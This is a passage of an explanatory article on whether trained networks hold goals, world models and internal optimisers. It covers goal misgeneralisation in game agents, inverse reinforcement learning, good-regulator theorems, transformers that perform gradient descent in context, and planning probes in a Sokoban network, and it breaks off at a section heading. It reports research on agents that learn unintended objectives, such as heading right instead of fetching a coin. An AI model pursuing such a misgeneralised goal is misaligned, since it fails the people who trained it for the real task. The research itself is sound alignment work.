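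| Coin moved | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Usually ran to the end |
| Character can pass through the end wall | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Carries on through it | Carried on through it |

In the test with the permeable wall, the agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. This fits "go right" better than "go to the end wall".

The training method also produced a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given position. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, its estimate peaked just before the agent passed through. So the part that chose the moves and the critic fitted different objectives, neither of which was getting the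 coin. Someone who inferred the agent's objective from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

None of this shows that the agent represents "right" as an objective, since a habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it.

More varied training largely solved the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could handle coins placed anywhere in it. When the coin isn't always at the end of the level, running right scores worse than fetching the coin, so training can favour fetching it.

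### Keys, gems and crosses

An agent can also pursue something that was only a means to its reward during training. In the game Keys and Chests, an agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. It took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

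A low score in a test like this could also come from incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a check for this in the same game, based on how many keys the agents carried. The test levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably putting too much weight on collecting them. The counts suggested that the agents were still capable enough to pursue the wrong goal.

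It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour seemed to matter more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in their own mazes. Their agents generalised by shape more than by colour, and most strongly by the shape of a cross. The two studies used different objects, and a diagonal line may be less distinctive than a cross.

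Brown and Young trained 108 agents. Some learned to reach a single object, such as a blue ring, while others learned to reach one object and then had further training on another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs, and ran each pair 100 times. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had met in training. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

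probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent for guessing. This consistency is surprising because each maze in this training contained only one object, so the agents never had to choose.

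The scores rank outcomes, but Brown and Young calculated them. An agent that simply moved towards whatever looked most like a cross would also choose consistently.

The agent's choices also depended on its training history. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, and reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from this history. In the model, a few hidden numbers determine which objects the agent prefers, and these numbers are adjusted step by step in the direction that would have earned more reward in training. The model also predicted preferences well for kinds of training not used to fit it. This is a demanding test of an as-if description, because the model has to predict the preferences before anyone sees the agent choose.

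### Redirecting a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

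Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. Always guessing that the agent would choose the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, so the choice is partly predictable from the layout. The straight-line distance from that square to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. A program that compared routes by length would not need the straight-line distance once it had the number of steps, so the agent's behaviour looks more like attraction to something nearby than a comparison of routes.

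A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers inspected these grids and found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. They tested these channels by activation patching in 200 mazes. When they replaced the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the network's preferred move where the routes split changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, but they seem to carry something else as well.

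The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of a correct step along the path there. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving real cheese to the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target.

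Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representations of a goal. But the edit is like giving a new destination to the map program or the route table, and either would then send the driver somewhere else. The experiment is good evidence that the network stores and uses the cheese's location, but not that it compares alternatives.

### A reward for every policy

The coin agent's behaviour fits several objectives, and in fact every policy fits at least one. Take any policy π that always makes the same move π(s) in the same situation s, and define a reward as follows:

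R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

π earns 1 at every step, and no policy can earn more, so π is optimal. The proof applies equally to a chess champion and to a fielder who always runs the wrong way.

This reward is useless for prediction, because writing it down means listing what the policy does in every situation. If the agent did something unexpected, an observer could change the list to match. "Go right" is much shorter than a list of the agent's moves, and it implied a prediction about the permeable wall that could have been wrong. Saying that a system acts as if it maximises an objective is therefore informative only if the objective is much simpler than the behaviour and the observer specifies it before making the new observations.

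The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation that Langosco and colleagues give similarly compares two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent pursues one of a fixed list of rewards, or that it follows some policy without a goal. They tested this in a small grid world, with one reward on the list for each accessible square. One policy kept going to the place where the goal had been in training, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for another policy, which had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. But the method uses only the path, so a table with a suitable move for every square would also count as goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues add that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

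Recovering a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, if the reward depends only on the situation, the policy's move in every situation must lead on average to a next situation with at least as high a value as any other move would. This value is V from the Bellman equation.

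Suppose an agent always moves right along a corridor of five squares. A reward of 1 in the last square makes this behaviour optimal, and so does a reward that grows with each square to the right. A reward of zero everywhere does too, because every move is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose between rewards. One of their methods, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, favours rewards that are zero in all but a few situations. That method would favour the reward in the last square, but if the coin and the wall are both there, it could not show which of them the reward is for.

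These methods assume that the agent is good at getting its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, which is any procedure, good or bad, that turns a reward into a policy. Every reward is then compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a possible planner that produces it whatever the reward.

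Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot just choose the simplest combination of planner and reward, because the simplest combinations include useless ones, such as a planner that takes the highest immediate reward paired with a reward for doing whatever the agent does. Any sensible combination also has an opposite of about the same complexity. For example, an agent that always moves right may be perfectly maximising a reward for being on the right or perfectly minimising a reward for being on the left. Part of this argument is informal, since how simple a combination is depends on the language used to describe it. Watching for longer would not help, because they already assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy. The observer has to add assumptions about the agent's reward or its planning. With an artificial network, researchers can at least look inside it for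 evidence about its planning.

### Does competence require a model?

Behaviour might still show that a system has an internal model, since it is hard to see how it could control a world it cannot predict. Several theorems appear to support this, but "model" has different senses in them.

In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator whose response r, together with an event s in the system it regulates, determines an outcome z. They called the regulator optimal if it keeps the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much they vary, as low as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event, so that r = h(s) for some function h.

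To see why, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in ways that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by dropping the response that leads to the rarer one, so it is not optimal. If two responses to an event lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one and become simpler.

The theorem is weak because Conant and Ashby count the function h itself as a model. If pulling a lever produces the same outcome whatever happens in the system, an optimal regulator can pull it every time. By their definition, that regulator is a model of the system even though it ignores the system completely. The route table and the program that searches a map also both count as models. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered these unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth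 called theirs perhaps the "most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". In his modified version of the theorem, a limit on the information available to the regulator can force it to build a real model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result about a narrower class of agents. By a world model they mean an estimate of how likely each next situation is after each action. They assume that the environment has a finite number of situations, that the agent can see which one it is in and can get from any of them to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent must accept goals as instructions, including sequences of up to n sub-goals and choices between sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of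 some next situation, the agent's choices then determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 if the agent can handle 11 sub-goals and at most 0.07 if it can handle 101.

The method is like finding out what a gambler believes by offering a series of bets. In an invented example, a lever works 70 per cent of the time. The agent's task is to press one of two buttons to choose a goal, either "at most k successes" or "more than k", and then to achieve it in ten pulls of the lever. When k is 6, a good agent picks "more than 6", which has a 65 per cent chance. When k is 7, it picks "at most 7", which has a 62 per cent chance. From the point where the agent changes its choice, an observer can infer that the lever works about 70 per cent of the time.

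Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. They also proved that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in one step. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original result to randomness and to agents that see only part of their environment.

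Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem does not show that an agent uses the model to plan. For example, someone could draw much of the town's map from the route table, because there must be a street between two junctions whenever the table sends the driver straight from one to the other. But looking up a route in the table doesn't involve consulting a map. The theorem also doesn't apply to the coin agent, which takes no instructions and has learned only one task.

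An observer also has to know which goal the agent is pursuing at the time in order to recover the model. Richens and colleagues contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a model. An observer who has only the behaviour has to assume either the goal or the model to infer the other.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that every good regulator has a model, but only in the sense that an observer can interpret it as having one. They assume that time passes in steps and nothing happens by chance. The observer chooses which joint states of the agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the two stay within the good states forever. The observer can then assign each internal state of the agent a belief, which is a set of states the environment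 might be in. These beliefs change consistently as the agent receives new input, and they always imply that its goal is met.

Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. It turns the heater on at 20 degrees and off at 24, and the temperature changes by at most one degree per step. An observer could interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is between 19 and 24 degrees while the heater is on, and between 20 and 25 while it is off.

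Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator, but it has only one internal state, so its supposed belief never changes, unlike a detective's beliefs, which change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer must begin by building a model. An interpretation of a system as having beliefs must match how the system behaves, but it requires no particular mechanism inside. An observer could ascribe beliefs about the ball, in this sense, to a fielder who only cancels optical acceleration, so the theorem cannot settle whether fielders predict where the ball will go.

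## Transformers that solve a regression problem from examples

Mini and colleagues could trace only part of what their maze network computes. On a much smaller task, researchers have built a learning algorithm into a network by hand and checked whether training produces the same weights. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and the algorithm is gradient descent, which normally runs outside a network to adjust its weights.

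A transformer turns its input into a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers. Its attention layers pass information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron layers that alternate with them process each token separately. Large transformers can learn a new task from a few examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning.

In the simplest version of the task, each sequence uses a rule of the form y = wx. The network is given several pairs (x, y) that follow the rule, then a new x, and has to predict its y. The next sequence has a different w, so the network can't store the answer during training and has to work it out from the pairs. In most experiments, x is a list of about ten numbers and w gives a weight to each. Finding w from the pairs is called linear regression.

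### One gradient step in one layer

The usual objective in linear regression is to make the squared errors small:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The slope of this loss is Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ, and gradient descent subtracts η times the slope from w, where η is the step size. If w starts at zero, the terms containing w vanish, and one step gives

w = η Σ yᵢ xᵢ

The prediction for a new x is then η Σ yᵢ xᵢ x.

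An attention layer can compute the same sum. It gives every earlier token a key and a value, and gives the current token a query. It multiplies the query by each key to get a similarity, multiplies each value by its similarity, and adds up the results. Before multiplying the values, standard attention applies softmax, which turns the similarities into positive shares that add up to 1. Linear attention skips this step. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed how to set the weights of a linear attention layer so that it performs the gradient step. In effect, the key is xᵢ, the query is the new x and the value is η yᵢ.

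Suppose the pairs are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2), the step size is 0.1 and the new x is 3. The rule is y = 2x, so the right answer is 6. Gradient descent computes w = 0.1 × (2 + 8 + 2) = 1.2 and predicts 3.6. The attention layer computes similarities of 3, 6 and −3 and multiplies them by the values 0.2, 0.4 and −0.2. It then adds the products, 0.6, 2.4 and 0.6, and so also gets 3.6, without computing w.

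A second layer can take a second step because the first layer also updates the pairs, by subtracting the value predicted with w = 1.2 from each y. This leaves 0.8, 1.6 and −0.8. The same calculation on these remainders adds 0.48 to w and raises the prediction to 5.04. Each further layer removes 60 per cent of the remaining error, much as the thrower's corrections did, but all the steps happen in a single pass through the network.

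### What training finds

This construction shows what a transformer could do, but a trained one might reach similar answers in another way. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on sequences of ten pairs, with a new rule for every sequence, and compared it with the hand-built layer on 10,000 new tasks. The two layers made nearly identical predictions, which changed in nearly the same way when the new x changed.

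The researchers then compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the hand-built ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets performed as well as either. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once per sequence. When they applied the same damping to the trained layer and to gradient descent, the error fell in exactly the same way for both.

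In another test, inputs came from a wider range than in training, and the trained layer's predictions got worse at the same rate as those of gradient descent. In the example above, doubling every x but keeping the rule y = 2x makes one step of size 0.1 overshoot to w = 4.8, so the prediction for x = 3 is 14.4 instead of 6. As with the astronauts who moved too early, this shared mistake is more informative than shared success would be. Together, these tests make the one-layer result unusually well supported.

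Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that such a layer can do no better. They assumed that the inputs and the hidden rule come from standard bell curves and that the y values contain some noise. The best possible predictor is then ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. For single-number inputs, ridge regression gives

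w = Σ yᵢ xᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + penalty)

A linear attention layer can multiply and add, but it can't divide by a quantity that depends on the inputs. Mahankali and colleagues showed that the layer's average error depends on how far its implied w is from the ridge solution, and that it gets closest by computing η Σ yᵢ xᵢ with a single step size η for all sequences. For three single-number inputs and almost no noise, their formula gives η = 0.2, so the layer would predict 7.2 in the example. An η of 1/6 would have given exactly 6, but the layer has to use the same η for every sequence.

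They also proved that the best layer still performs one step of linear regression when the y values come from a neural network with random weights instead of a linear rule. The algorithm therefore depends heavily on what the layer can compute. Someone who saw only the algorithm might wrongly conclude that the training problems were linear.

### Deeper networks and longer sequences

With more layers, the trained network no longer matches plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained five-layer network did better than five ordinary gradient steps. It closely matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up gradient descent. But the researchers had to fit two numbers for each layer to get this match, and averaging the trained and hand-built weights now increased the error.

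These networks were also trained directly on regression, whereas language models learn by predicting the next token. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, therefore trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest sequences, a fixed linear rule produced each item from the one before, and the rule differed between sequences. To learn this rule by regression, a network first has to pair every item with its successor. Probes recovered the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output, so training had produced something like this pairing.

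When the researchers supplied the pairs ready-made, a single linear layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. For deeper linear networks, they found a formula that reproduced the network's behaviour using only 16 numbers per attention head (the basic unit of an attention layer), compared with 3,200 in the network itself. However, they found the formula hard to interpret as a particular optimisation method.

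Standard transformers, with softmax and multilayer perceptrons, are harder still to analyse. As sequences got longer, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the researchers' proposed algorithm. The match is more convincing because they had tuned the algorithm to predict well rather than to resemble the network. They also replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear one. When the items contained enough numbers, this made little difference except in the first layer, so results from simplified attention may carry over to standard attention on these tasks. Probes also recovered the next item more accurately from later layers, but almost any method that improves its answer in stages would produce that pattern.

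A characteristic mistake provides better evidence. The researchers gave the trained transformers ordinary regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The networks used these examples to improve their predictions, although they had never trained on this task. But a network that pairs every item with its successor also pairs y₁ with x₂, which have nothing to do with each other. The error rose at first before it fell, and a least-squares program with the same false pairs made the same mistake. (Least squares means finding the rule with the smallest total squared error.)

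### A solver built into the network

If transformers approximate least squares over many layers, a layer that solves the problem outright might improve them. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer and found that a two-layer model, with one standard layer and one of the new kind, predicted their artificial sequences better than a seven-layer transformer. The first version was too slow for large models. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) made the layer practical for language models with up to a billion parameters.

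At each token, the new layer finds the linear rule that best maps the keys so far to their values. The best rule minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, with errors on older tokens counting less where the network has learned to forget them. The layer finds this rule in a series of steps using conjugate gradient, a standard method for solving linear equations. In the example with three pairs and almost no penalty, it would return 6.

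With a billion parameters and 50 billion tokens of training text, MesaNet predicted text about as well on average as a transformer with the same overall design, doing better early in a text and worse later. It scored 41.8 per cent on tests of recalling information from the input, compared with 52.3 per cent for the transformer. MesaNet is a recurrent network, which means it carries a memory of fixed size from token to token, and it did better on most tests than other recurrent networks.

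The extra-time test works well on MesaNet because engineers can set the number of solver steps. Cutting the steps below the usual 30 made predictions worse, especially late in a text. When each solver instead stopped once it was accurate enough, the solvers averaged about nine steps with no loss in performance.

Like Google's catching planner, MesaNet contains an optimiser that people wrote. But training determines the keys and values, and so what problem each solver works on. Von Oswald and colleagues note that training discovers the objectives but not the optimisers. An engineer could also change the objective directly, without retraining. In the example, raising the penalty to 6 would halve w and change the prediction from 6 to 3. MesaNet's success shows that such a solver is useful in a language model, but it doesn't show that ordinary transformers have learned to build one.

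### Rival algorithms

Gradient descent may not be the right description of ordinary transformers. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that trained transformers behave more like iterative Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. In the example, the exact answer is Σ yᵢ xᵢ = 12 divided by Σ xᵢ² = 6. Newton's method keeps an estimate M of 1/6, replaces it at each step with 2M − 6M², and sets w = 12M. If M starts at 0.1, gradient descent and Newton's method give these predictions for x = 3.

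| Prediction | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.600 | 3.600 |
| Second | 5.040 | 5.040 |
| Third | 5.616 | 5.846 |
| Fourth | 5.846 | 5.996 |

Gradient descent and Newton's method give the same first two predictions, so researchers could distinguish them only in a deeper network. After those two predictions, each Newton step does as much as all the previous gradient steps together, and the gap between the methods grows quickly.

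Fu and colleagues trained a standard transformer on linear regression and fitted a separate readout to each layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Each middle layer improved the prediction by about as much as three steps of Newton's method, and some layers improved it by as much as hundreds of steps of gradient descent. The transformer also performed well when the inputs varied far more in some directions than others, which slows gradient descent badly but hardly affects Newton's method.

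This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in these networks, but weaker evidence for Newton's method. Fu and colleagues compared predictions and rates of improvement, whereas researchers studying the single layer had matched weights. They also report a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can reach the same speed by approximating the division indirectly. Researchers who favour gradient descent and those who favour Newton's method may partly be describing similar calculations under different names.

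Other descriptions can match the outputs exactly. In the example, ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives w = 12/7 and predicts about 5.14. Bayesian averaging can give the same number. It starts with a bell curve of possible values of w around zero, weights each value by how well it explains the three pairs, and takes the average. If the curve and the noise both have a variance of 1, this average is also 12/7. Ridge regression picks the w with the lowest penalised error, while Bayesian averaging uses every w without picking one. No test of the outputs could tell the two methods apart, so a transformer that matches ridge regression might not be minimising anything.

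### Is this an internal optimiser?

Both *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* and *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* call the learned process mesa-optimisation, a term from Hubinger and colleagues. For a single layer, the term seems too generous. The layer multiplies and adds according to a fixed formula, without computing the loss, comparing values of w or checking its answer. The squared error explains where the formula comes from, much as the equations of motion explain why a fielder's rule works.

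Deeper networks come closer to optimising. In the hand-built version, each layer passes on the difference between every y and the current w's prediction, and the next layer reduces these differences. The network therefore represents its errors and acts on them. It still doesn't compare options, but neither does ordinary gradient descent, which most people would call optimisation. If a trained network does run many such steps, it is hard to deny that it optimises the fit between a rule and some examples. However, it has no preference about what happens outside its input. The researchers who studied the Sokoban network in the next section likewise say that this is not agentic optimisation.

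Researchers also risk reading gradient descent into computations that don't perform it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a transformer would give the same output if the examples were removed from its input and its weights were changed in a particular way. This equivalent change grows with each token, and they write the sequence of changes as gradient descent. They stress that the equivalence is mathematical and that the update is "never performed on the hardware".

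Their result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. They point out that any series of additions can take this form. If w changes by G, one can define the loss −Gw/h, which has slope −G/h, so a gradient step of size h changes w by exactly G. As with the reward that makes every policy optimal, the description is informative only if the loss is specified independently, as the squared error was in the regression experiments. Dherin and colleagues recover that loss for linear attention with suitable weights, and report that in experiments on linear functions the equivalent updates resemble ordinary fine-tuning.

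### How training data change the mechanism

The regression experiments used a new rule for every sequence, so a network could not succeed by recognising rules from earlier sequences. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a setting where this is possible. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, each defined by a table that gives the probability of moving from any of ten states to any other.

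A network can predict the next state in two main ways. It can work out which familiar chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities, or it can count which states have followed the current one so far. Recognising the chain takes a shorter sequence, but only counting works on a new chain. Networks trained on a few chains learned to recognise them, while networks trained on many suddenly began to count. With an intermediate number, the network counted for a while, then switched to recognition and lost its ability to handle new chains.

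The two strategies use different circuits. Gibson and colleagues identified the circuits by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the counting circuit, the first attention layer adds a record of the previous state to each state. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and looks up which states followed them. Researchers call this an induction head. In the recognition circuit, the second layer combines information from the whole sequence into a summary of the chain, which later parts of the network use to retrieve stored probabilities.

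The counting circuit produces the same estimates as a search for the probabilities that make the sequence most likely, but it does not search. Recognition is closer to the route table, with an extra step to decide which table applies. Both circuits came from the same design and training objective, so an observer could not have used either to predict which circuit would form.

### Language models and arithmetic

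Language models train on much more varied data, and researchers disagree about whether any of these accounts applies to them. Fu and colleagues describe two opposing studies from 2023. Dai and colleagues concluded from language tasks that a model learning from examples in its input behaves much like one fine-tuned by gradient descent. Similar behaviour is weak evidence that the two learn by the same method. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argues that real language models do not learn from context by gradient descent.

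The mechanism a language model uses for arithmetic can be untidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested whether four models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters had learned a general procedure, like the column subtraction children learn, or had memorised the answers. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

The researchers used activation patching to find the parts of each model that mattered. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and multilayer perceptrons in the middle and later layers then produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the correct answer's score stayed at about 96 per cent of its original value. They then narrowed the circuit down to individual neurons. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

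Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One becomes active in subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond when one of the two numbers falls in a certain range. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest, though no single neuron finds the answer. In an invented example, one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, a second those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers from 155 to 165, so 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

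Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They classified 91 per cent of the most important neurons as following at least one such rule, and found the same mechanism from early in training. The rules generalise to many sums outside the training data, so they are not a list of stored answers. They are not a general procedure either, because each covers only part of the range, and the model could fail where too few overlap.

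From their outputs alone, the regression layer and the arithmetic circuit can both look as if they carry out a mathematical method. The layer's weights match a formula, which supports that description, but the neurons in the arithmetic circuit are evidence against it. The difference may come from training, since the layer had only one problem to solve and a language model has to use its weights for everything it does. Nikankin and colleagues selected prompts that the models answered correctly and asked for the answer immediately, in a single token. A model that writes out its working could carry out column subtraction, even if it relied on the same heuristics for each digit.

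## A network that plans in the puzzle game Sokoban

Rules of thumb like those in the arithmetic circuit seem badly suited to Sokoban, a puzzle in which one careless move can make a level impossible to finish. The player moves around a small grid and has to get every box onto a target square. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so moving a box left requires standing on its right. A box in a corner can't be moved again because the player can't get behind it. A box against a long wall can only slide along it, so the level can't be finished if there is no target beside the wall. Even a box on a target can make the level impossible if it blocks the way for another.

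In the experiments below, a typical level is a 10 by 10 grid with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent earns 1 point for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and a fraction of a point at every step.

### Training without a planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play from these rewards alone, without giving it the rules of the game or a search procedure (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). The network has three layers, each with 32 channels. Each channel is a grid of activations that correspond to the squares of the board. All three layers run three times before every move, and their activations carry over to the next move. In each run, small sets of weights called kernels combine each square's activations with those of the neighbouring squares. The same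 kernels apply everywhere on the board.

After a billion steps of play, the network solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen. Two other designs, which had some planning machinery built in, solved 84 and 56 per cent. When the researchers raised the number of boxes from four to seven, performance fell by only 3.5 per cent.

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from few examples and benefit from extra time, and their network did all three. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Such a network might be closer to amortised optimisation than to search, and its success on new levels isn't enough to tell which it is.

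### Extra time and pacing

The extra-time test is easy to run on this network, because researchers can hold the agent still while the layers keep running on the same image. Guez and colleagues found that up to ten idle steps at the start helped the network solve about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI trained their own copy and measured a gain of 4.7 per cent from six idle steps (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024). On the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early without it. The extra time seems to prevent the greedy mistakes that make a level unsolvable.

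The copy also sometimes walked in a loop near the start of a level, returning to the same square without touching a box. This looks wasteful, since every step reduces the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels and found that most began within the first five steps.

The researchers suspected that the loops gave the network time to compute, and tested this. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start removed about 75 per cent of the early loops. When they replaced a loop with the same number of idle steps, the agent made the same moves as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained new networks with an idle action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often idling replaced the loops, while the total time spent looping or idling stayed roughly the same.

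These results are good evidence that the loops are useful because the network keeps computing during them. But the agent may only act as if it were pacing in order to think. Training rewards a policy that avoids pushing boxes until it has a good route, and a habit of wandering whenever no route is strong enough would achieve this. The network wouldn't need to represent that it needed more time.

### Reading and changing the plan

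Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside the network. They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The probes could also predict "never" for either one.

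The simplest probes used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. They still did much better than similar probes that used the board directly, so the network had already computed much of what the probes predicted. The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the arrows matched its later behaviour increasingly well.

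The evidence that the network evaluates these routes is less direct. In some levels the arrows first followed an obvious route that was blocked and then switched to a longer one that worked. This looks like evaluation, but the probes can't show what caused the switch.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the routes affect behaviour by building levels with a short and a long path to the same goal. Without edits, the agent took the short path. They then edited the activations so that the network represented squares on the short path as "never" and a square at the start of the long path with a direction along that path. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long path, and compared these edits with random ones of similar size.

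| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, using the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. Edits made with the probes worked much better in every layer, and the arrows elsewhere on the board often changed to fit the new route. However, the levels were simple, and the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step.

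Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024 on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted the direction of a box's push with over 90 per cent accuracy even 50 steps ahead. Editing the activations to send a box in a chosen direction worked 49.3 per cent of the time, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked 82.5 per cent of the time. Many of the failures were pushes that would have left the box stuck. When the researchers imposed a poor route and then stopped editing, the network usually found a better one and followed it, which is more like the map program after a road closure than the route table.

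The probe also helps explain the loops. At the start of a loop, the plan it read was less accurate than at comparable moments in other levels. The plan then grew by 2.03 squares per step during the loop, compared with 1.37 outside loops.

### How the network builds a route

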